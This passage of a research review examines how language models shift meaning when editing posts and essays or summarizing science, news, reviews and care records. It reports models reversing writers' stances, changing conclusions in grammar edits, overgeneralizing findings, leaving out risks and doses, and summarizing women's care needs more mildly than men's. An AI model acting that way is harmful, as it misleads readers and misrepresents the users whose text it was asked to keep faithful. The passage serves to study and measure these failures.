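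The model had a standing instruction to make posts clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning. The request came in three versions: improve the post, polish it, or make it more engaging. The third tends to conflict with the standing instruction because a more engaging post usually has a stronger tone.

The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) as follows.

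1. An embedding model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar texts get similar numbers.
2. The researchers average the embeddings of human texts in favor of the topic, and separately those of texts against it.
3. The new text's score depends on which of the two averages its embedding is closer to.
4. Five classifiers, each with a different embedding model, do this independently. The final score is their average, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

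The bias of an edit is the score after editing minus the score before it. Moving a post from 0.30 to 0.45 gives a bias of 0.15, as does moving one from 0.70 to 0.85. Together, the classifiers put 86.6% of the Twitter posts and 90.1% of the arguments on the correct side.

For each topic, the main analysis used up to 200 correctly classified posts from each side. It left out edits that moved a post across the 0.5 midpoint, because a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their own view. The main results therefore show how far the models strengthened or weakened opinions without reversing them.

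### Which way the edits lean

Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, moved Twitter posts towards "in favor" on every topic except atheism. The other models leaned in largely similar ways, although the lean was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the study, lists gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism among the positions that models favored. Models leaned against atheism and the death penalty.

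Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to write a statement on each topic and scored the statements in the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias of its edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in bias. Atheism was an exception, since the models wrote favorably about it when asked directly but made other people's posts less favorable to it. A test that only asks a model for its opinions could therefore miss bias in its edits.

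A separate analysis covers the posts that changed sides. For Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna, the table gives the share of posts that crossed the midpoint in each direction.

| Topic | Gemma, against to for | Gemma, for to against | Luna, against to for | Luna, for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
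| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

If the changes were random, about as many posts would cross in one direction as in the other. This happened with Gemma's edits of posts about Trump, but on most topics nearly all the crossings went one way. Including the posts that crossed did not much change the direction of the results.

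Some of these reversals are obvious without a classifier. A small Llama model took a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder and returned one that ended in #ProChoice. A Ministral model edited a sarcastic post about melting ice, tagged #climatechangehoax, into an earnest warning tagged #ClimateAction. The Ministral model seems to have missed the sarcasm, so misreading the source may explain some of the lean.

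### From one edit to a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues based their network model on one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the new model, people repeatedly average their starting view with the edited posts they read. The weight they give to their starting view is called stubbornness, written λ. An edit turns an opinion *x* into m × x + (1 − m) × ν, where m is the weight of the writer's opinion and ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral.

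Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5 and has a stubbornness of 0.2, with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7. One edit turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a shift of 0.02. After one round of reading, people's opinions are at 0.516, after two at 0.528 and after three at 0.536. They settle where another round changes nothing:

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07)

This gives 0.28x = 0.156, so x is about 0.557. The final shift of 0.057 is nearly three times the effect of a single edit. In general, if everyone is equally stubborn and influence is spread evenly enough,

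final shift = (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − m(1 − λ)) × average shift from one edit

With m = 0.9, the network enlarges the shift only if stubbornness is below about 0.47.

The AI acts like an extra neighbor that influences everyone and whose opinion stays fixed, so the direction of the shift depends on where a group starts. The tool that raises a group from 0.5 would lower one that starts at 0.8, because it pulls both towards 0.7.

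These formulas assume that the AI edits every post in the same way, that readers take the edited opinion for the author's own, and that nobody hears news from outside the network. The researchers relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users. The simulated AI edited the posts of 60% of users, and the size of each edit was based on Gemma's measured behavior. On abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit, though this was the largest ratio across many settings and is not necessarily typical.

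Nobody has measured such a shift on a working platform, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study. LinkedIn has since withdrawn its post-improvement button, a model for the experiment, after more than two years of use.

### Grok's explanations of posts

A platform can change the lean of its AI tools by changing their instructions. On X (formerly Twitter), users can press "Explain this post" to get three short points of context from Grok, xAI's model. This task is looser than paraphrase because Grok adds information, but readers use the result to interpret someone else's words.

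Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the feature from the instructions that X has made public. They gave Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each, and collected 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 labeled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the stance and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated runs, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice posts by 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

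The instructions include four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers removed them one at a time, repeating the test each time. The one that mattered asks for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Including it raised the difference in support by about 20 points. Without it, Grok showed no statistically significant lean in its support or opposition.

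Because the model and the posts stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the instruction caused most of the lean. But the test covers only one topic, and the posts date from 2016. The labels also don't measure accuracy. A claim labeled pro-life or pro-choice can still be true and relevant, because the examples that GPT-5.4 worked from include some factual statements labeled as taking a side, such as a comparison of the risks of abortion and childbirth.

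Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law restricts such leanings. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems whose intended purpose is to influence votes, but a tool for improving or explaining posts has no such stated purpose.

### Essays edited by models and by their writers

Abdulhai and colleagues studied longer texts. In a trial, 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and the share of their essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 20% to about 34%, for example.

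Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how much to use it. People with no firm view may have relied on it more, and their essays would have been more neutral even without it. Heavy users also had the model write much of the text, which is closer to open-ended writing than to paraphrase. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a model rewords a finished text.

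The researchers' other experiment is more relevant. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. The students' second drafts show what people did with the same comments.

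Each model worked under five instructions, and the labels in the paper can give a wrong impression of how much freedom the model had.

| Label | What the prompt asked for | Freedom to change the content |
|---|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay | Considerable |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length | Considerable, despite the label |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar | Little |
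| Completion | Treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay | Very great |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas in more detail and depth | Great |

None of these prompts includes an explicit instruction to keep the meaning, though a request to revise for grammar implies it. The large changes under the "minimal" prompt are therefore weak evidence that models ignore requests for a light edit.

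The researchers converted the drafts into embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in one direction, to a region with no student essays. The models' general revisions had 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives. The students usually changed the frequency of each type of word by less than 5%.

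One grammar edit clearly altered a conclusion. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "persistent cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It still concluded that America was not ready, which contradicts the new reason, but it dropped "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent but do not count them, and this one example does not establish a rate.

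### Whether embedding distance measures meaning

An essay's embedding reflects its wording, tone and subject as well as its claims. If a model rewrote 86 essays in the same formal style and kept every claim, their embeddings could still all move in one direction. Readers cannot distinguish this from a shared change in opinion by looking at the plots.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) used an embedding model to compare each of 8,327 texts with two altered versions. One was a near-copy with a single fact changed, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium". The other was a restyled version that kept all the facts. The model rated the near-copy as closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. On a scale where identical texts score 1, average similarity to the original was 0.99 for the near-copy and 0.83 for the restyled version.

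This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the faithful rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, and similarity fell as the rewrites got longer. The test also used one small embedding model. But even among the least expanded rewrites, the false version scored clearly higher on average. Training on such examples helped, though the model still scored the false version higher about 70% of the time.

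The distance between embeddings can be large when only the style has changed, and almost zero when a fact has changed. It could easily be small for an error like Claude Haiku's reversal of "perks" and "cons". The distances that Abdulhai and colleagues report are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the meaning changed.

On the project's website, Abdulhai and colleagues state that models shift meaning more than human editors do even when the prompt asks only for grammar edits. This is the least secure of their main findings, because the shifts from grammar edits were small when the models did not have the expert's comments. Without the comments, the essays moved by 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding scale. With them, the essays moved by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that followed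 them had reason to change the content.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a second embedding model and got similar patterns, which makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one model. But both models may mix style with content, so their agreement doesn't show whether the style or the content changed.

Other work suggests that much of the change is in form. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had older open models improve arguments, including the same students' essays. The largest, a Llama model, merged sentences five to eight times per student essay on average, but added or deleted fewer than one sentence. Even so, the tone of the English texts became more negative, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found increases in both positive and negative words. The studies used different models and measures, so which way editing shifts the tone remains unsettled.

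Style and meaning are also hard to separate in some texts. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models rewrote personal stories with fewer contractions and first-person words, and replaced explicit reasoning with more abstract interpretation. If "I quit because my boss shouted at me" becomes "the experience taught me the value of respect", the reader no longer learns why the writer quit.

### Whether classifiers mistake polish for conviction

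The stance scores of Tsirtsis and colleagues also come from embeddings, so they have a similar weakness. In one of their examples, the writer of a post asks Hillary Clinton to stop sending emails and adds that they will still vote for her. A Qwen model made the request more cheerful, and the score rose from 0.72 to 0.98, although the writer promises the same vote in both versions. In another example, the atheism score of a list of biblical commandments fell from 0.24 to 0.07 after a Ministral model added emojis and a blessing, even though neither version mentions atheism.

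If polishing only made every opinion look firmer, it would not shift the average score. A supportive post might rise from 0.7 to 0.8 and an opposing one fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and with equal numbers on each side the changes would cancel. A shift in the average needs something that moves both sides' scores in the same direction. A friendlier tone could do this, because the classifiers were trained to recognize opposition from Twitter posts, some of them abusive. A politer version of a post against feminism might therefore score as less opposed even if it made the same claim.

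Friendliness would also help explain why Gemma made posts more favorable to both Trump and Clinton, which would be strange if the cause were a political opinion. It might even explain the atheism exception, since many of the posts against atheism are warm expressions of faith.

Classifier errors are another reason for caution. Random errors could not produce a split of 60.8% to 0.4%, but errors that mostly go one way could produce part of it. Of the 14 sets of texts (abortion appears in both collections), Gemma reversed opposing posts most often in those on feminism, climate change, abortion arguments and gun control. The classifiers were least accurate on three of these. On the fourth, climate change, they had their lowest score on a measure that gives both sides equal weight.

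Tsirtsis and colleagues ran several checks:

- They used five embedding models so that the result would not depend on one.
- They scored posts about abortion with classifiers built from one-sentence arguments, and the reverse. Accuracy stayed at 83% to 84%.
- They told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views. The lean in favor of abortion grew weaker and even reversed as the instruction became more conservative.

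The last check shows that the scores respond to political content, but not how much of the lean under a neutral instruction comes from content rather than tone. The test across collections used only human writing, so it doesn't measure how accurate the classifiers are on prose that a model has polished.

Polishing a text also affects software for other tasks. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) told models to correct or smooth scientific claims without changing their meaning, then measured how much the rewording changed the probability that an automatic checker gave to a claim being supported.

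### What human readers infer

Ratings by human readers can show whether these shifts matter beyond a classifier's scores. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 people in the United Kingdom to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version, which the writers could edit. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

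The AI-assisted versions made writers seem more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100 and more confident by 7.8. "Extreme" here means further from the middle in either direction, not a lean towards one side. Abdulhai and colleagues, by contrast, found neutral essays. The tasks may explain the difference, since the British writers had to give the model their opinion first, while the American participants could ask it for a whole essay.

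Constraining the task with a source text cut the distortion by about half but did not remove it. Across 20 scales, including clarity and friendliness as well as opinion, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a number for the writer's stance. It was 6.0 when the model had a full paragraph to "improve" and 4.8 when it had one to "rewrite".

Readers may also mistake polished writing for strong conviction. When they rated a writer as more extreme, they also tended to rate the writer as more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and the text as clearer (0.52). This confusion is a measurement error in a classifier, but it has a real effect on human readers, who come away with a different idea of what the writer thinks even if every claim is intact.

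Such differences can also affect readers' own opinions. In a further test with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions towards the writer's side by 1.41 points more than human ones did. Where the AI version had changed readers' impressions little, it did not shift opinions significantly more than the human one. This supports the network model's assumption that edited text influences its readers, though the AI versions here came from bullet points rather than finished paragraphs.

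### Newer models and attempts at a fix

Neither main study tested the strongest models available in late 2026. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku are smaller or older models, as are most of the nine that Tsirtsis and colleagues used. Their newest, GPT-5.6 Luna, reversed the stance of far fewer posts than Gemma did on most topics, but it still reversed about a fifth of those opposing gun control. Better models may therefore reduce the problem without ending it.

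A stronger instruction may not be enough either. Röttger and colleagues added 113 words to the prompt, warning the model that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and telling it to preserve the writer's stance. The distortion fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. They then had the model write several versions and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent stance. This cut the distortion to 3.4 points.

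However, the share of writers who preferred the AI version to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Writers had also liked how the usual AI text made them seem more confident and clear, and the selected versions made them seem less so. A company that chooses its editing tool by user preference would therefore have a reason to keep the more distorting one.

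## Summaries: faithful sentences that leave a different impression

A summary leaves out most of its source, so each of its sentences can be true while the whole gives the wrong idea. An edited post is easier to check because it usually keeps every point its author made, which lets a reader compare it with the original sentence by sentence.

### Three ways a summary can mislead

Suppose a model has to summarize this result in one sentence: "In a trial with 120 adults over 65, 54% of those taking the drug slept better after eight weeks, compared with 41% of those taking a placebo. Six people on the drug had a fall, compared with one on the placebo."

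| Summary | Failure | Support in the source |
|---|---|---|
| "Older adults who took the drug slept better and felt less anxious." | Unsupported claim | None for the part about anxiety |
| "After eight weeks, 54% of those on the drug slept better, compared with 41% on the placebo." | Omission | Full |
| "The drug improves sleep in older people." | Wider scope | Partial, from one small trial |
| "Only about half of those on the drug slept better." | Less favorable tone | Full |

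People usually call the unsupported claim a hallucination. The omission could do more harm, because a woman with brittle bones might rather sleep badly than risk a fall, and the summary gives her no reason to ask about falls. In a third kind of failure, the model rewords a claim from the source and changes its scope or tone.

### What faithfulness scores measure

Most tests of summaries look for unsupported claims. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) did much to establish the method in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They had people mark the parts of one-sentence news summaries that the article did not support, and found such parts in more than 70% of the summaries. Later researchers often split a summary into separate claims, check each one against the source, and calculate

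faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

The sentence about sleep and anxiety makes two claims, one of them supported, so it scores 50%. The sentence that omits the falls scores 100%, because nothing in the formula depends on what a summary leaves out. Detecting omissions takes a second measure:

coverage = important points in the summary ÷ important points in the source

Someone has to decide which points are important. The same sentence scores 50% for coverage if those points are the better sleep and the falls, but 100% if only the better sleep counts.

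A strict checker accepts a reworded claim only if it must be true whenever the source is true. Such a checker rejects "The drug improves sleep in older people", since one trial cannot establish that. A lenient checker accepts that sentence because the source contains evidence for it, and both checkers accept "Only about half".

Error rates for current systems vary widely. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) cites BBC research that found GPT models misrepresented the news in 15% of summaries, Perplexity in 17%, Copilot in 27% and Gemini in 34%. In the 2026 hospital test in San Diego, the doctors mentioned invented or incorrect content only five times in their comments on 147 summaries. The two tests used different texts and different definitions of an error, so they don't establish that medical summaries are safer than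 news summaries.

### Scientific findings that become general truths

Peters and Chin-Yee themselves studied changes of scope. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The 200 abstracts came from eight leading journals, half of them medical and half covering science more broadly. Two experts then recorded whether each text contained at least one of three kinds of broad conclusion:

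- a generic claim, which describes a whole category without a word such as "many" or a number, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would limit it to the people studied
- a recommendation in place of a finding

A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and largely agreed with the experts.

One abstract concluded that young people with type 2 diabetes who took dulaglutide once a week, at either of two doses, controlled their blood sugar better than those on a placebo through 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This summary omitted the doses, the period and the placebo, and added a claim of safety that was not in the original conclusion.

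The table shows the share of the 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, that contain at least one broad conclusion. The right-hand column shows the results when the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
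| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that Llama 3.3 was 39 times as likely as the original abstracts to generalize, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Llama's summaries generalized 89% of the time, about four and a half times the abstracts' 20%. A share of 20% gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and a share of 89% gives odds of about 8.1, which is 32 times as high. Statistical adjustments raise this to 39.

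The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, although their shares rose with each version. Six other models did differ, according to the paper, but ChatGPT-4.5 met only the usual threshold for significance, not the stricter one the researchers set because they ran several analyses.

### Which way the scope moves

In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the six newer models together broadened claims in 210 of 600 summaries under the simple request and narrowed them in 18. If the models had changed scope at random, the two counts would have been about equal. Claude 2 showed no such tendency to broaden, with claims broadened in 10 of 200 summaries and narrowed in 13.

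The lean also depends on the kind of change. These are the counts for GPT-4 Turbo's 200 summaries under the request for accuracy:

| Change | Broader than the source | Narrower than the source |
|---|---|---|
| Between specific and generic claims | 47 | 8 |
| Between past and present tense | 47 | 4 |
| Between findings and recommendations | 10 | 8 |

Of the three kinds of change, turning a finding into a recommendation was the most likely to make a doctor act, but it was also the rarest. GPT-4 Turbo turned recommendations into findings nearly as often as it did the reverse. The bias toward one direction was almost entirely in generic wording and tense.

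Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference tuning may be responsible, since raters may favor confident, widely applicable answers over hedged ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may also overestimate how credible generic claims are. Where the researchers could control temperature, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, so the models' most probable wording was often more careful than the wording random sampling produced.

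The request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models, and every model that received it except Claude did worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because they are trying not to, but they have not tested the idea. Another explanation is that the request may have produced summaries with more claims. If each claim has a 10% chance of being too broad, a summary with two claims has a 19% chance of including at least one that is, and a summary with six has a 47% chance.

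### The comparison with experts

Scientists and reporters overgeneralize too, so a fair test needs human summaries for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee used *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest in which medical experts summarize new studies for other doctors. They compared its summaries of 100 articles with summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

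This, too, is a ratio of odds. If 40% of the experts' summaries were broad, for example, the ratio would imply about 76% for the models, less than twice as many. The odds also varied widely around this average. They were 17 times the experts' for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times for DeepSeek, but only about twice for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers used it through its programming interface. The comparison included no Claude models, so it left out the models that had stayed closest to the abstracts.

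In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that both baselines are narrow. Journals keep abstracts brief and cautious, and the digest is for clinicians. Readers of a summary often want to know what the findings mean, and scientists generalize freely in their discussion sections. On this view, the study measures how far summaries depart from cautious wording but doesn't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

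One of the paper's own examples supports him. A study had stated that its results supported using the Mediterranean diet for patients who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that such patients should consider it a preferred diet, and the coders counted this as a shift from a finding to a recommendation. Few readers would act differently depending on which sentence they read.

The objection is weaker for full articles, which have room for discussion and interpretation. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were more than six times as high for the models' summaries as for the articles. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalizations are warranted, but they argue that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for the model's own inference. That is a sound reason to count the dulaglutide sentence as an error, because a doctor needs the dose and the period, but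 it gives little reason to worry about every change from "was" to "is". The study's rates are best read as rates of broader wording, an unknown share of which would mislead a reader.

Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers add a hidden instruction telling models to report results in the past tense. This would remove one of the three kinds of broad conclusion, but a model could still write "dulaglutide was effective and safe" and omit the dose.

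Nobody seems to have repeated the full study with the models of late 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on just one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same generalizations did not reliably appear, but Grawitch calls the test anecdotal. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) examines a related question about AI agents that carry out research.

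### Framing in news summaries

A news summary can keep the scope of every claim and still favor one interpretation of the event. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems and counted a summary as framed if it did this through emphasis, omissions or wording. In one case, the human summary reported a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system wrote instead that a "growing scandal" over meat products had hit the country, which conveyed alarm without naming the animals.

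Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed, and experts labeled 320 summaries to check them. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, and they considered 16.3% of the summaries with the opposite verdict to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the rates:

framing rate = 0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p)

where *p* is the share of summaries that the GPT models called framed. If *p* is 60%, the corrected rate is about 53%, which was the rate for human summaries of political news. If *p* is 24%, the corrected rate is 31%, the human rate for health and science. Large models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded both. The correction assumes that the GPT models misjudge every system equally often. If they took fluent writing for framing, the large models would get rates that are too high.

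The comparison with human summaries is also limited because the researchers did not measure whether each summary was more framed than its article. If a BBC article described a scandal, a system that repeated the word was faithful, and the neutral human summary changed the tone. None of the systems is newer than 2024. Models with extra training on human summaries of BBC articles produced framed summaries less often than the versions without it, so framing seems to depend on the examples a model learns from and is not an inevitable result of shortening a text.

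Readers may resist an obvious slant. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite political news in a neutral or extreme tone, with balanced or one-sided framing, and showed the versions to about 180 Americans. According to the abstract, the extreme tone lowered trust and framing had subtler effects. The introduction instead reports minimal changes from tone and larger ones from framing, so the paper does not settle which matters more. The rewriting was also deliberate, and readers would have much less to notice in a summary that only adds the word "scandal".

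### Reviews, interviews and the decision to buy

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42% of cases.

Some of these differences must be labeling errors. When Alessa and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with the star ratings of 500 reviews, it was right 92% of the time. Suppose it mislabels 8% of texts, and its errors on a source and its summary are unrelated. Even if no summary changed the tone, the labels would differ in about

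2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7%

of pairs. The true figure is probably lower, since a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label in the same way. Still, the two Llama models' rates for reviews, 14.5% and 14.9%, are very close to this.

The two newer models did worse than the older ones. Gemma 3 27B changed the label in 26.5% of reviews and 41.9% of interviews, and Qwen3 4B changed it in 27.8% and 45.9%. Labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain rates that high.

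An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives the direction of the changes for the four older models. Added up, they come to:

| Model | Reviews, more positive | Reviews, more negative | Interviews, more positive | Interviews, more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
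| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

For three of the four models, favorable and unfavorable changes in the sentiment of reviews nearly cancel out. The most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models more often toned down praise than invented it. Shoppers who read many such summaries would get a more neutral impression of the products, but not, on average, a much more favorable one. Phi-3 Mini's summaries, however, were clearly less favorable to the products than the reviews were.

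The researchers also measured whether summaries gave too much weight to the opening of the source. They divided each source into three equal parts and compared embeddings to see which part the summary most resembled. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was closer to the beginning than to the middle by more than a fixed margin. A review that opens with praise and ends by reporting a broken battery could produce a summary that is mostly praise.

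The 0.05 margin on the similarity scale is a rule of thumb, and an opening sometimes deserves more weight, for instance when an interviewer introduces the subject. Alessa and colleagues argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid, but the chair who oversaw the paper's peer review replied that summarizing an interview would then be pointless.

Alessa and colleagues recruited 70 people to test whether changes of tone affect decisions. Some read original reviews of products such as headsets and radios, and others read summaries. The researchers chose cases in which the summary had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. People said they would buy the product in about 84% of cases after reading the summary, compared with 52% after reading the review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

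The paper describes this result as people being 32% more likely to buy. The difference is 32 percentage points, which is an increase of about 62% over the original 52%. UC San Diego's news article on the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, opens by saying that customers *are* 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary. Peters and Chin-Yee's coders would have marked that sentence as a generic claim in the present tense. The sentence also leaves out that the researchers had selected the summaries for their extreme changes.

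In the earlier breakdown, only about 4% of review summaries changed from neutral or negative to positive. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points, the average over all summaries would rise by about 1.3 points (0.04 × 32). The effect on the market as a whole is therefore small, even though the effect on a buyer who reads a misleading summary is large. Summaries that toned down praise would probably offset some of the increase, but the experiment did not test them.

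The full headline of Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* also includes a hallucination rate of 60%. That figure comes from a separate test, in which models had to judge whether news from after their training was true, so it is not an error rate for summaries.

Alessa told Live Science that changes of framing in summaries of healthcare documents or school applications could also affect how people see a patient or a student. The shopping experiment partly supports this, because it shows that a change of tone can alter a choice when readers have little else to go on. It does not show how large the effect would be on a doctor, who has training, can consult other records and the patient, and may be liable for a mistake. A doctor in a hurry might still rely on the summary more than a shopper does. The experiment also included no human-written summaries,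 and Alessa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether models alter the tone more than people would.

### Care records with the gender swapped

Care records are a more serious case because social workers use them to decide how much help an older person needs. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took descriptions of 617 people, with an average age of 82, from a London local authority's files. Llama 3 wrote a second version of each description, changing only the person's gender, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" with the same dementia and the same one-bedroom flat. Rickman left out records that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

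Four models then summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B, both from 2024. A fair model should write the same summary for both versions, apart from the gendered words and some random variation.

Gemma did not. The table counts words and groups of terms in all its summaries.

| Word or group of terms | Women | Men |
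|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "require" | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |

When one 84-year-old living alone was described as a man, Gemma wrote that he had a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility. When the same person was described as a woman, it wrote that, despite her limitations, she was independent and able to maintain her personal care. In another pair of summaries, the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". The word "text" appears so often because Gemma tended to begin women's summaries with a statement that the text described their needs, and men's with the needs themselves. In a short summary, that opening also takes up space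 that could have gone to a diagnosis.

A faithfulness check would pass "health complications", because the source supports it. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms absent from the originals and found only 18 invented diagnoses, about one per 1,600 summaries. The gap between men and women therefore came mainly from omission and wording.

Software that measures sentiment rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. In a care record, a more positive tone can make a woman seem to need less help than a man in the same condition. Similarly, a summary of an asylum interview could harm the applicant by making their fear sound milder. Who is harmed by a change in tone depends on the decision that follows. If a summary of a product review is too positive, for example, the buyer may lose some money.

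Gender differences were less consistent in the older models' summaries, but a single one could still matter. Given two records identical except for gender, BART wrote that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" and left this out for the man. Over the whole collection, it used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, which is too few to rule out chance.

Rickman did not test whether care workers make different decisions after reading such summaries. Care workers usually also meet the person, which should correct some false impressions, though Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect this to remove the effect entirely. A manager would also struggle to notice the gender difference in daily work, because Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms for men, which is too small a difference to notice in a single file, and a real file has no opposite-gender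 version to compare it with.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, themes or individual words. It had also written the swapped versions, which might have given it some advantage, but Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in length. A test on about 400 invented case notes also found clear differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3. So two models of similar size and age can behave very differently on the same task. But Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized material from Wikipedia, so a local authority would have to test a model on records like its own before relying on it.

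## Medical translation

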